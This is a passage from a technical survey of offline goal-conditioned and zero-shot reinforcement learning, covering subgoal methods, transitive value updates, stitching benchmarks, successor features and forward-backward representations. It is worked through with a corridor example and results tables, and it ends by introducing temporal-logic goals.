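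Short segments can also leave out information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes an agent that chooses left or right at the start, passes through a long series of states that look the same either way, and succeeds only if it went left. A learner that sees only short segments from the middle can't tell which choice was better, however much data it has. N-step learning can still work if the states record the first choice and the data include both ends of the journey, because the values can then carry the outcome back from one segment to the next.

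### Proposing subgoals

HIQL, which Park, Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits the policy in two. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works:

- The high-level policy receives the state s and the final goal g, and proposes a subgoal w. It learns from states that the recordings reached k steps later, and favours those for which V(w,g) − V(s,g) is large.
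- The low-level policy receives s and w, and chooses an action. It imitates recorded actions, and favours those that lead to a state s′ for which V(s′,w) − V(s,w) is large.

Both policies use the same value function, but the values they compare are easier to tell apart. Suppose the goal is 200 steps away in the long corridor and each subgoal is 25 steps away. The high-level policy compares states that are 175 and 225 steps from the goal. Their values differ by 0.068, which is 25 times the difference of 0.0027 between the agent's two neighbouring cells. The low-level policy compares neighbouring cells, but for a goal only 25 steps away, so their values differ by 0.016.

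Subgoals also simplify what the policy has to learn. Even with perfect values, a single policy network must learn the best action for every distant goal, which in a maze means learning the whole layout. The low-level policy only needs to learn the layout nearby.

HIQL still learns its values one step at a time, so the errors still build up. Across OGBench's mazes, its average success falls from 87% in medium mazes to 51% in large ones and 21% in giant ones. OTA, a 2025 method by Ahn, Choi and colleagues, uses multi-step updates for the high-level values and reaches 68% in giant mazes. Hierarchy can also lower success rates. On the single-cube task, HIQL succeeds 15% of the time, compared with 53% for GCIVL, which learns values in the same way but has a single policy.

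One possible reason is that the low-level policy receives a compressed description of the subgoal that was trained to predict values. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) shows that such a description may not be enough to choose an action. For example, from cell 3 of the corridor, goals 1 and 5 both have a value of 0.81. A description that contains only the distance to the goal, 2, is enough to predict both values perfectly but not to choose between left and right. A policy that receives this description can't respond to the goal correctly, even though the value function has no error.

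SHARSA, a method from Park, Frans and colleagues, combines subgoals with multi-step value updates. It generates several candidate subgoals by imitating the recordings, picks the one with the highest value, and uses imitation again to reach it. It was the only type of method that made real progress on all four of their hard tasks. Multi-step values and subgoals each helped on different tasks, which suggests that long distances cause separate problems for the value function and the policy. SHARSA still relies on short segments of the recordings being near-optimal, and it didn't master all four tasks even with a billion transitions.

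### Planning over waypoints

An agent can also find subgoals by search. It stores states it has visited as points on a graph and connects two points when the learned distance between them is short. A standard search then finds the shortest path to the goal, and the policy takes the agent from one point to the next, so the value function only has to be accurate over short distances.

The search is sensitive to errors because it selects the shortest path, which tends to include links whose distances are underestimated. If the value function wrongly connects two points on opposite sides of a wall, the planned route may go straight through it. Zhang adds that building the graph and estimating its distances are difficult when states have many dimensions.

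A waypoint may also leave out something the agent needs to continue. If it specifies only a position, a hopping robot can reach it while falling over. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud studied this problem in *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026), using planners that provide waypoints only during training. RIS, an existing method, trains the policy to take the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint halfway there. RIS did well in three of five environments but had trouble with the hopping and walking robots, where arriving in the wrong posture can ruin the next part of the route.

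Their own method gives the critic both the policy's final goal and a waypoint whose reward the critic should predict. It adds up these predictions for all waypoints on the planned route and trains the policy to maximise the total, so an action that reaches one waypoint but makes the later ones unreachable gets a low score. The method had the best average results across the five environments, but all the methods in this comparison relied on a planner the researchers wrote by hand.

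Waypoints can also help an agent collect useful data. In Swaminathan and colleagues' online method, the agent picks a new waypoint every 25 steps. It randomly samples 32 states it has recently visited and chooses the one whose embedding best matches the goal's. In a U-shaped humanoid maze, the method succeeded 8.4% of the time (95% interval ±9.6 points), while the versions without waypoints never succeeded. In an open room, where the agent could walk straight to any goal, waypoints lowered average success during training from 97% to 87%.

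Zhang's algorithm gives the agent an extra reward for reaching certain intermediate states, without making those states goals. It uses an auxiliary value function to find recorded states that seem to bring the agent closer to its goal. On average, this improved on ordinary goal-conditioned Q-learning. However, it depends on the auxiliary values measuring progress accurately, and extra rewards can change which behaviour is best.

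### Joining two half-journeys

*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) replaces one-step updates with an older rule that sets V(s,g) to the largest product V(s,w) · V(w,g) over all waypoints w. Each round of updates doubles the length of the paths covered, so a 1,000-step path takes about ten rounds instead of 1,000, with far fewer successive updates in which errors can build up.

Earlier versions of this idea had mostly worked only in small mazes and grids. When a network estimates the values, a maximum over all waypoints will select any whose value is much too high. Transitive RL therefore uses only waypoints that lie between s and g in the same recording. It also replaces the maximum with a regression that penalises low estimates more than high ones, which pushes the estimate towards the better waypoints. The table compares percentage success rates after training on a billion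 transitions. The "recorded distances" method trains the values directly on the number of steps between two states in a recording.

| Task | One-step updates | Recorded distances | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3 | 79 | 79 |
| Lights Out, 4 × 5 buttons | 19 | 47 | 97 |
| Lights Out, 4 × 6 buttons | 13 | 37 | 51 |

When the researchers tuned n for each task, n-step learning did about as well as Transitive RL. The main practical advantage of Transitive RL over n-step learning is therefore that it doesn't require tuning n.

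The method assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teleporter that sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. The goal is one step from the first place and ten steps from the second. The recordings contain a two-step route through the first place, so the rule gives a value of 0.99² ≈ 0.980, as if the agent could choose where to land. The true value is 0.938. More data won't correct this, because the rule converges to the value of the luckiest route.

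The restriction on waypoints causes another problem. If s and g never appear in the same recording, there is no waypoint between them, so the algorithm never trains V(s,g). GTRL addresses both problems by bringing back the one-step update. It draws half its training goals from the whole dataset and, for these goals, trains V(s,g) on the value of the next state, which averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes. For goals later in the same recording, it uses the larger of the one-step and half-journey targets, and reweights the data to reduce the bias of hindsight relabelling.

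On four OGBench tasks with random teleporters, GTRL averaged 42% and Transitive RL averaged 33%. The correction is probably incomplete, since choosing the larger of two targets still favours lucky outcomes. For pairs that share no recording, GTRL learns one step at a time instead of applying the half-journey rule.

### New goals close to familiar ones

A UVFA can estimate the value of a new goal by generalizing from similar training goals, so the estimate depends on which goals the network represents as similar. In the 2015 experiments, this worked fairly well when the new goals were scattered among the training goals, but much less well when they were all in a separate room.

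Suppose the corridor is bent into a horseshoe, so that cell 1 is beside cell 5, with a wall between them. If the network gives similar values to nearby positions, the high value of cell 5 will raise its estimate for cell 1. An agent in cell 2 may then step back into cell 1 and stay there.

Kang and colleagues found this error in OGBench's large ant maze and argue that such wrong generalisation is a fundamental bottleneck in offline goal-conditioned learning. The values that GCIVL learned with an ordinary network seemed to leak through the walls, while those learned with the quasimetric method of Wang and colleagues followed the corridors. To find out why, Kang and colleagues swapped the two networks. GCIVL's values leaked less with the quasimetric network, and the quasimetric method failed with the ordinary one, so they attribute the improvement to the network's structure rather than the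 training objective.

A quasimetric network was not a complete solution, since it tended to make GCIVL worse at manipulation. Kang and colleagues instead define the value as minus the straight-line distance between two embeddings:

V(s,g) = −‖x(s) − y(g)‖

Because separate networks compute x and y, the result does not have to obey the triangle inequality or be zero at the goal. The full method, LAVL, combines this formula with HIQL's two policies and a penalty for large jumps in value between consecutive recorded states. It scored best or tied for best on 20 of 22 OGBench datasets.

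Experiments in mazes give good evidence for their claim. When they gave HIQL a high-level value function trained with their method and left the rest unchanged, success on two maze datasets rose from nearly zero to over 80%. Sakib and colleagues also saw large gains in ant mazes with position features that help a network tell distant positions apart.

But other parts of LAVL matter too. In the giant maze with the moving point, the penalty on jumps raised success from 35% to 95%. On the task with several objects in one scene, LAVL reached 88%, but versions with quasimetric or ordinary metric networks stayed below 20%, which was worse than HIQL's ordinary network. So respecting travel distance can't be the whole explanation. The benefits of subgoals also suggest that policies have difficulties separate from errors in the values.

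A goal's coordinates can mislead a policy in much the same way. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that if the goal is behind a wall, subtracting the agent's coordinates from the goal's gives a direction straight through the wall. Their method adds a direction input meant to avoid this, and controlled maze tests showed that this input influences the agent's actions.

### Familiar states and goals in new pairs

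Suppose the agent has two corridor recordings, one from cell 1 to cell 3 and one from cell 3 to cell 5. It has seen cell 1 as a state and cell 5 as a goal, but never a trip from one to the other. Combining recordings to make such a trip is called stitching.

Q-learning can do this. It learns from the second recording that cell 3 has a value of 0.81 for goal 5. Updating the move from cell 2 to cell 3 with goal 5 then gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and the next update gives cell 1 the correct value of 0.6561. This works only if the algorithm updates moves from the first recording with goal 5, which never occurred there. Hindsight relabelling within a single recording would never pair those moves with that goal. Imitating relabelled attempts has the same limitation, as does contrastive learning that takes its positive examples from later in the same recording.

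OGBench tests stitching with "stitch" datasets, in which each maze recording covers only four cells. The agent may need to combine as many as eight of these recordings to reach its goal. The "navigate" datasets contain longer journeys. The table gives the success rates Kang and colleagues reported, as percentages averaged over eight training runs.

| Task | GCIVL | Contrastive | Quasimetric | HIQL | OTA | LAVL |
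|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, navigate | 16 | 83 | 75 | 91 | 92 | 93 |
| Ant, large maze, stitch | 18 | 11 | 18 | 67 | 84 | 92 |
| Ant, giant maze, navigate | 0 | 16 | 14 | 65 | 77 | 85 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 37 | 82 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, navigate | 0 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 92 | 83 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 79 | 80 |
| One cube | 53 | 19 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 83 |
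| Two cubes | 36 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 42 |
| Three cubes | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Scene with several objects | 42 | 19 | 5 | 38 | 30 | 88 |

Contrastive learning's success rate in the large ant maze drops from 83% to 11% when it learns only from short recordings. The quasimetric method drops almost as far, although the triangle inequality should let it combine distances across recordings. HIQL does fairly well in the large maze but not in the giant one, where the agent has to join more pieces. Among the methods that succeed with longer recordings, LAVL is the only one that does nearly as well with short ones in all three mazes. In the cube tasks, even LAVL's success rate falls from 83% with one cube to 11% with three.

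Chowdhury and colleagues tested five stitching tasks with a single policy and no subgoals. GTRL averaged 35% and Transitive RL 10%, mainly because GTRL also trains on goals from other recordings. The quasimetric method averaged 25%, but it scored 84% in the large maze for the moving point, where no other method scored above 34%. The agents received an idealised description of the goal in these tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

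### Goals farther away than any in training

Horizon generalisation means reaching goals farther away than any the agent has trained on. Suppose the corridor agent has only practised goals up to two cells away and has to go from cell 1 to cell 5. It can succeed if it acts as though the goal were a nearer cell on the way. In cell 1 it does what it would do for goal 3, and in cell 2 what it would do for goal 4. At cell 3, the real goal is two cells away, which is within its practised range.

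Myers and colleagues (2025) study planning invariance, the property that a policy takes the same action for a waypoint on the route as for the final goal. If the property holds exactly and the agent takes shortest routes to all goals up to n steps away, it can also reach goals 2n steps away, then 4n, and so on. But an ordinary network isn't guaranteed to have this property for goals outside its training range. RIS trains for it directly, but struggles with the hopping and walking robots. This shows that the property can be harmful when a waypoint specifies only a position, because the best action for reaching a position may differ from the best action for going beyond it.

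OGBench's results are only indirect evidence about horizon generalisation. LAVL's average success falls only from 94% in medium mazes to 85% in giant ones, but the agents train separately in each maze, so the giant maze is not new to them. The stitch datasets contain only short journeys, but many methods also draw training goals from the whole dataset, so some of those goals are distant. A direct test would be to train an agent only on nearby goals and then send it to distant ones in the same maze.

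## From goals to arbitrary reward functions

A goal-conditioned agent accepts only the kind of goal it was trained on, usually a state to reach. It can't take the instruction "go to either end of the corridor, but cell 5 is worth twice as much". A reward function can express this because it assigns a reward to every state. Several methods therefore replace the goal input with a description of a reward function.

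Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. The agent first learns about its environment without any rewards. When later given a reward function, it must produce a good policy at once, with no further learning or planning. A practical method has to exploit what the policies for different reward functions have in common, because there are too many reward functions to learn a separate policy for each, even if rewards are limited to some precision. With ten possible reward levels per cell, the five-cell corridor alone has 100,000 reward functions.

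### Linear for one policy, convex for the best

Suppose the agent now receives a reward for its current cell on every step, and the episode never ends. An agent that starts in cell 3 and always moves right is in cell 4 after one step and in cell 5 from then on. With a discount of 0.9, it spends 1 discounted step in cell 3, 0.9 in cell 4 and 0.81/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1 in cell 5. For any reward function r, the value of this policy is therefore r(3) + 0.9·r(4) + 8.1·r(5).

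The same holds for any policy π. Let M^π(s,s′) be the expected discounted number of steps that the agent spends in s′ after starting in s, which is the successor measure without the factor 1 − γ. Then

V^π(s) = sum over s′ of M^π(s,s′) · r(s′)

For a fixed policy, the value is linear in the reward. If two reward functions are added together, so are their values.

The best value is the maximum of this sum over all policies. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so the best value for a mixture of rewards is at most the same mixture of the separate best values. From cell 3, the best value is 8.1 if the only reward is 1 at cell 5, and it is the same if the only reward is 1 at cell 1. With a reward of one half at each end, the best value is only 4.05, because the agent can't be at both ends at once. If the reward is w at cell 1 and 1 − w at cell 5, the best value is 8.1 times the larger of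 w and 1 − w.

In some environments, the values of single goals don't determine the best value for a combination. Suppose an agent makes one choice that takes it to X, Y or Z, where it stays. In one environment, each action leads to one of two places with equal probability: X or Y for the first action, Y or Z for the second, and X or Z for the third. In another, each action leads to a different favoured place with probability 0.5 and to each of the other two with probability 0.25. The agent's best chance of reaching any one place is 0.5 in both environments, so they have the same V(s,g) for every state and goal. Yet its best chance of reaching either X or Y is 1 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. In the corridor, the agent can work out which cells are neighbours from the table of values, but it would have to plan again for each new reward.

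### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, use the linear part of this relationship. They describe each transition by d numbers called features, such as whether the agent has just picked up a certain kind of object, and assume that every reward of interest is a weighted sum of these features. When the features depend only on the current state, r(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features and w is the list of weights.

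The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted sums of the features:

ψ^π(s,a) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ], starting with state s and action a

The value for any weights is then Q^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a)·w. Each feature acts as a reward in its own Bellman equation, so the training rule is the usual one applied to d numbers at once:

ψ(s,a) ← ψ(s,a) + η [ φ(s) + γψ(s′,π(s′)) − ψ(s,a) ]

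When the reward function changes, the agent finds w by linear regression, choosing the weights that best predict the observed rewards from the features. It doesn't need to learn ψ again. In the corridor, a designer could use five features, one for each cell, each equal to 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. The successor features for starting in cell 3 and always moving right are then (0, 0, 1, 0.9, 8.1), and w is the list of the five cells' rewards.

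This evaluates old policies on a new reward, but the agent also needs a policy for that reward. Barreto and colleagues' answer is generalised policy improvement (GPI). In each state, the agent evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = the action a that maximises [ max over i of ψ^πᵢ(s,a)·w ]

Suppose the agent has stored two policies, "always left" and "always right", and the new reward is 1 at cell 3. From cell 3, each policy earns 1 and never returns. Under GPI, the agent values stepping left at 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, because switching to "always right" would bring it back to cell 3 on the second step. Once outside, it prefers to return, so it moves in and out of cell 3 forever, which is the best possible behaviour for this reward.

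Barreto and colleagues proved that GPI does at least as well as the best stored policy from every state. If the estimated values are wrong by up to ε, the shortfall is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). They also bounded the loss compared with the best policy for the new reward, provided that each stored policy is optimal for its own weights wⱼ:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · [ φ_max · (distance from w to the nearest wⱼ) + ε ]

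where φ_max is the largest length of the feature vector. The agent should therefore do well on a task similar to one it has already solved. The bound can be very loose, though. With the two stored corridor policies and a reward of one half at each end, it allows a loss of about 14.1, but no policy can earn more than 5. The actual loss is zero, because GPI takes the agent to the nearer end.

In the first experiment, an agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones on its way through four rooms. Each of the 250 tasks lasted 20,000 steps and set new rewards for three classes of objects. Successor features with GPI earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and improved on the other 8 as it learned. The researchers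 had supplied the distance to each of the 12 targets as a feature, so the 8 new tasks required no new features.

If a reward lies outside the span of the features, no weighted sum of them can reproduce it, and the fitted weights may lose information that matters. Suppose the corridor's features are just 1 and s − 3, the cell's position relative to the middle. Regression over the five cells gives the same weights, (0.2, 0), for a reward of 1 at cell 3 and for a reward of one half at each end. The agent therefore behaves the same way for both, although it should stay near the middle for the first and move away from it for the second.

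If the fitted reward is off by at most δ in every state, the value of any policy is off by at most δ/(1 − γ), so the best policy for the fitted reward is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) worse than the best policy for the true reward. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees for GPI to rewards outside the span. It also shows that the rewards of earlier tasks can serve as the features, so they don't have to be designed by hand.

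### One network for many policies

Barreto and colleagues store separate successor features for each old policy. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, replace them with a single network ψ(s,a,z), much as the UVFA replaced separate value functions. The input z is a list of reward weights that identifies a policy, namely the best one for those weights. The value of that policy for a possibly different reward w is

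Q(s,a,w,z) = ψ(s,a,z)·w

The training rule moves ψ(s,a,z) towards φ(s) + γψ(s′,a′,z), where a′ is the action that maximises ψ(s′,a′,z)·z. The reward w doesn't appear in this rule, so the agent can learn about policies for rewards it has never received. The algorithm samples z from a distribution the designer chooses, for example around the weights of the current task.

For a new reward, the agent finds w as before. It can then set z to w and rely on the network to generalise, as a UVFA does, or it can apply GPI over a set of policies, such as those for the training tasks. The error bound has two terms. The first grows with the distance between w and the nearest z in the set, and the second grows with the network's error on the policies in the set. Setting z to w removes the first term but may increase the second, because the network may be inaccurate for weights it hasn't trained on.

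Borsa and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traveller who wants coffee and food. One place has excellent coffee and no food, another has excellent food and no coffee, and several others have some of each. To find these mixed places, the traveller must first accept a small penalty for exploring. GPI with one policy for coffee alone and one for food alone never explores. Neither policy would choose a mixed place afterwards, so exploring appears to bring a penalty and no benefit. A single network trained on the same two tasks, but with randomly sampled z, quickly came close to the best behaviour for all mixtures of the two.

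They also tested an agent in a three-dimensional room containing TVs, balls, hats and balloons. It trained on four tasks, each rewarding one type of object, and then faced new combinations of these rewards without further learning. Some combinations included negative rewards, which the agent had never experienced. Their method did considerably better than ordinary UVFAs. When training sampled z close to the four tasks, GPI over the training policies worked better than setting z to w. Sampling z more widely nearly closed this gap.

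The method can represent the same span of rewards as ordinary successor features. Choosing z from a wider set gives the agent more policies, but doesn't let it distinguish between two rewards that the features represent identically.

### Forward-backward representations

Successor features require someone to choose the features. Touati and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* that using one feature per goal would require infinitely many features in a continuous space. Their forward-backward (FB) representation instead learns the features by predicting where the agent will go.

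The method trains two networks. The forward network F(s,a,z) describes the future after action a in state s, and the backward network B(s′) describes how an agent can get to s′. Both output d numbers, and z is also a list of d numbers. Let ρ be the distribution of states in the training data. The definition has two conditions:

M^π_z(s,a,s′) = F(s,a,z)·B(s′)·ρ(s′)

π_z(s) = the action a that maximises F(s,a,z)·z

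The first condition makes F and B reproduce the successor measure of each policy π_z, and the second defines those policies. To turn a reward function into an input, the agent averages B over the data, weighted by the reward:

z_r = average over s from ρ of r(s)·B(s)

If both conditions hold exactly, π_z with z = z_r is the best policy for r. Multiplying the first condition by r(s′) and summing over all s′ shows that the value of any policy π_z for r is F(s,a,z)·z_r. When z = z_r, this value is F(s,a,z_r)·z_r, which is what the policy maximises. The policy therefore always takes the best action according to its own value function, so it is optimal by the Bellman equation.

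An exact representation for the corridor needs five dimensions if rewards depend only on the cell. If all cells are equally common in the data, B(s) can be a list with a 5 in position s and zeros elsewhere. Then z_r is the list of rewards, and F gives the discounted time that the best policy for z spends in each cell. For a reward of one half at each end, z_r = (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5) and F(3, right, z_r) = (0, 0, 1, 0.9, 8.1), which gives a value of 4.05. This z_r is the average of the inputs for goals 1 and 5, but the value is not the average of the values for those goals, because F also depends on z.

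Training needs no rewards. The algorithm draws a transition from s to s′, a random z and an unrelated state s⁺ from the data, and minimises

[ F(s,a,z)·B(s⁺) − γF(s′,a′,z)·B(s⁺) ]² − 2F(s,a,z)·B(s)

where a′ is the action that π_z takes in s′, and the algorithm holds the prediction from s′ fixed during the update. As in Blier and Ollivier's δ-DQN, one term moves the prediction for an unrelated state towards its discounted value at the next step, and the other raises the prediction for the current state.

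If the learned product F·B is off by ε on average, the resulting policy's value falls short of the optimal value by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. If z_r has fewer dimensions than an exact representation needs, it also loses information about the reward. Touati and Ollivier note that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. If B(s) consisted of 1 and s − 3, averaging would produce the same input, (0.2, 0), for the middle-cell reward and the two-ends reward, just as regression did.

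*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* compares the method with goal-conditioned Q-learning in two mazes, a simulated robot arm and Ms. Pac-Man. Given enough dimensions, it matched Q-learning at reaching goals, and in Ms. Pac-Man it learned faster than Q-learning with HER. With only 25 dimensions in the grid maze, the agent often stopped right next to its goal, because a short vector blurs the details of the reward. Touati and Ollivier also add and subtract B vectors to set new tasks, such as reaching a target while avoiding forbidden places or going to the nearer of two targets. They show successful routes for these tasks but don't report success rates.

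*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes FB as more expressive in theory than successor features, because fixed features don't limit the rewards it can represent. Touati and colleagues consider the difference smaller than it looks, since with d dimensions both methods guarantee the best policy only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. In practice, FB has the advantage of learning which family to cover, and a designer can enlarge that family by increasing d.

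Both methods also assume that the objective is a sum of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that standard FB policies are generally suboptimal for other objectives, such as spending equal time in every state.

### Doubts about one representation for all rewards

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, question how well FB's guarantee holds in practice. They prove that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. The corridor has ten such pairs, which all count if rewards may depend on the move as well as the cell, and a robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the error in the best values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier's bound still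 holds, but a short vector limits how small ε can get.

Training may not converge either. Each change to F changes the policies, which changes the successor measures that F is supposed to predict. The standard proof that repeated Bellman updates converge doesn't apply here, and Zheng and colleagues leave open whether another proof might. They trained FB on an environment with three states and three actions, small enough to calculate the correct successor measures. After 100,000 updates, its predictions still had an error of about 0.04.

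Their alternative, one-step FB, breaks the loop by learning the successor measure of only the policy that collected the data. For a new reward, the agent takes the action with the highest value under that policy. In the same small environment, all the measured errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 updates. However, one-step FB learns something different from the original version. It accurately describes the recorded behaviour, and improving on that behaviour once may not be enough to reach the best policy.

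On ten groups of simulated control tasks, one-step FB nevertheless scored 1.4 times as high as FB on average. Much of the gain came from a four-legged robot, whose score rose from 246 to 645. One-step FB did slightly worse than FB with a two-legged walker and in an ant maze with teleporters.

Neither version did well at reaching goals in OGBench. The table compares their success rates, as percentages, with those that Kang and colleagues reported for two methods trained specifically to reach goals. HILP, another zero-shot method in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, learns a distance between states.

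| Task | FB | One-step FB | HILP | HIQL (goals only) | LAVL (goals only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 | 91 | 93 |
| One cube | 2 | 3 | 30 | 15 | 83 |
| Scene with several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 | 38 | 88 |

The agents in the two papers were trained under different conditions, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but most are too large to ignore. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the results are weak partly because a reward at a single goal state makes z depend on that state's B vector alone, so an error in that vector is not averaged out with errors in others.

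### The price compared with training on one task

Touati and colleagues measured the loss on 13 simulated control tasks. They compared each zero-shot method with TD3, a standard method for continuous actions, trained from scratch on the same recordings with the task's rewards attached. With good recordings, FB reached 85% of TD3's performance. The performance of successor features depended heavily on the choice of features. Of the ten kinds tested, one based on slowly varying patterns over the state space did well, while most of the others gave inconsistent results.

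The recorded data matters because a forward-backward representation trained offline must estimate the values of actions that may not occur in that data, which *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies as a source of error. An agent that gathers its own data must instead explore well. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) proposes choosing exploratory behaviour according to how uncertain the learned representation is, and reports that this reduces the amount of data the agent needs.

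Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, applied FB to a much harder problem, controlling a simulated human body with 69 action dimensions. Few of the policies that FB could learn for such a body would look like useful human movement, so the researchers added a penalty that keeps the policies close to human motion, based on about 29 hours of recordings. The recordings contain body positions but no actions or rewards, and the agent learned to produce the movements through its own practice.

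The resulting model, Meta Motivo, converts three kinds of instruction into the same kind of vector. A reward becomes the reward-weighted average of B, a pose to reach becomes B of that pose, and a movement to imitate becomes the average of B along the movement. The table compares two sizes of the model with methods trained separately for each task, and with Goal-TD3, a goal-conditioned policy trained on all goals.

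| Test | One task at a time | Goal-TD3 | Motivo, 25 million parameters | Motivo, 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on 45 rewards | 249.7 | – | 151.7 | 179.9 |
| Poses reached (%) | 98 | 44 | 48 | 66 |
| New movements followed (%) | 94 | 91 | 83 | 84 |

On the 45 reward functions, the smaller Motivo model achieved 61% of the performance of TD3 trained on each one, and the larger model achieved 72%. The comparison slightly favours TD3 because Tirinzoni and colleagues used its best result from five training runs. The smaller model needed about 12 seconds to process a new reward and carry out a 300-step attempt. A planner with access to the true simulator earned about 18% more reward than the smaller model but took at least 30 minutes per attempt.

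Some of the lost reward may not matter to users. Fifty people watched clips of the smaller Motivo model and TD3 performing the same tasks. They judged the two about equally successful on the reward tasks, but found Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. TD3 uses whatever movement maximises the stated reward, whereas Motivo also draws on motion recordings, which reflect preferences that the reward leaves out. The recordings also limit Motivo, which has trouble with movements very different from them, such as those on the ground. It also can't handle objects or navigate, because it senses only its own body.

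*BFM-Zero* (2025) brought this kind of control to a physical robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. A single policy can optimize a reward, reach a goal pose or track a movement without retraining. Its training was designed to bridge the gap between simulation and reality. *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) also targets real humanoids but builds on goal-conditioned policies.

Successor features and FB remained the leading approaches to zero-shot control in April 2026, according to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), which credits their strong results and the little computation they need for a new task. Their training still rarely targets the tasks that users will set. For instance, the original FB algorithm draws z from a fixed random distribution. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) explains that the distribution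 of later tasks is usually unknown, and shows how to optimise average performance directly if the designer assumes one. An agent with a limited number of dimensions can then devote them to the rewards that the designer considers likely.

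## Goals that are not states to reach

Assigning rewards to individual states can express many goals that a single target state can't, such as going to either end of the corridor. It still can't express "visit cell 1, then cell 5", because the reward for arriving in cell 5 would depend on whether the agent had already been to cell 1, and the agent's position doesn't record this.

### What a target state leaves out

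A target state fails to capture each of these goals for a slightly different reason:

- Avoid cell 4. The agent could enter cell 4 and leave again, so its final state doesn't show whether it succeeded.
- Stay in cells 4 and 5. Reaching a target happens at one moment, but this goal is never finished, because the agent could leave at the next step.
- Visit cell 1, then cell 5. In cell 3, the agent should move left before it has visited cell 1 and right afterwards. No fixed target gives both moves.
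- Visit cells 1 and 5 in either order. The agent can't be in both cells at once, and it has to choose an order. From cell 2, the trip takes five moves if it starts with cell 1 and seven if it starts with cell 5.
- Reach cell 5 cheaply. The cost depends on the moves, and a wasteful trip ends in the same state as an efficient one.

In *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, Ghosh, Gupta and Levine (2018) gave a simulated four-legged robot the task of reaching a target without crossing a dangerous region. Under a goal-conditioned policy that received only the target, the robot walked straight through the region and scored −760, far below the score of a policy trained on the task's own reward.

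A goal-conditioned policy can still carry out parts of such tasks. In another experiment, the agent had to pass through 50 rooms in a set order. A second policy chose a new target every 50 steps, and the goal-conditioned policy moved the agent there. Two methods that learned without a goal-conditioned policy made no progress. But the second policy had to learn the order of the rooms from rewards, so a new order would require new training.

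### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing a whole sequence of states. Its basic units are propositions, which are true or false in each state. For the corridor, let c₁ mean "the agent is in cell 1", and so on up to c₅. Formulas combine propositions with ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and with four operators that refer to time:

| Formula | True when | Example |
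|---|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step | X c₂: be in cell 2 after one move |
| p U q | q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that | ¬c₄ U c₁: reach cell 1 without entering cell 4 first |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step | F c₁ ∧ F c₅: visit cells 1 and 5 in either order |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step | G ¬c₄: never enter cell 4 |

Only X and U are basic. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, define F p as "true U p" and G p as ¬F ¬p. Putting one operator inside another gives an order, so F(c₁ ∧ F c₅) means visiting cell 1 and later cell 5. The instruction "visit cell 1, then cell 5, and never enter cell 4 before cell 1" becomes

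¬c₄ U (c₁ ∧ F c₅)

A formula is either true or false of a given sequence, so LTL has no direct way to ask for the cheapest route.

### Adding memory to the state

To check this formula, an observer only needs to remember how far the agent has got. A small automaton can do this. It starts in q₀, reads the agent's starting cell and every cell after that, and changes state as follows:

| Automaton state | Cell 1 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cells 2 and 3 |
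|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: cell 1 not yet visited | q₁ | failed | q₀ | q₀ |
| q₁: cell 1 visited | q₁ | q₁ | done | q₁ |

The automaton's "done" and "failed" states are permanent. Suppose the agent observes the pair (s,q), where s is its cell and q is the automaton's state, and gets a reward of 1 when the automaton is in "done", which ends the episode. The reward is Markov again because it depends only on the current pair, so ordinary Q-learning applies.

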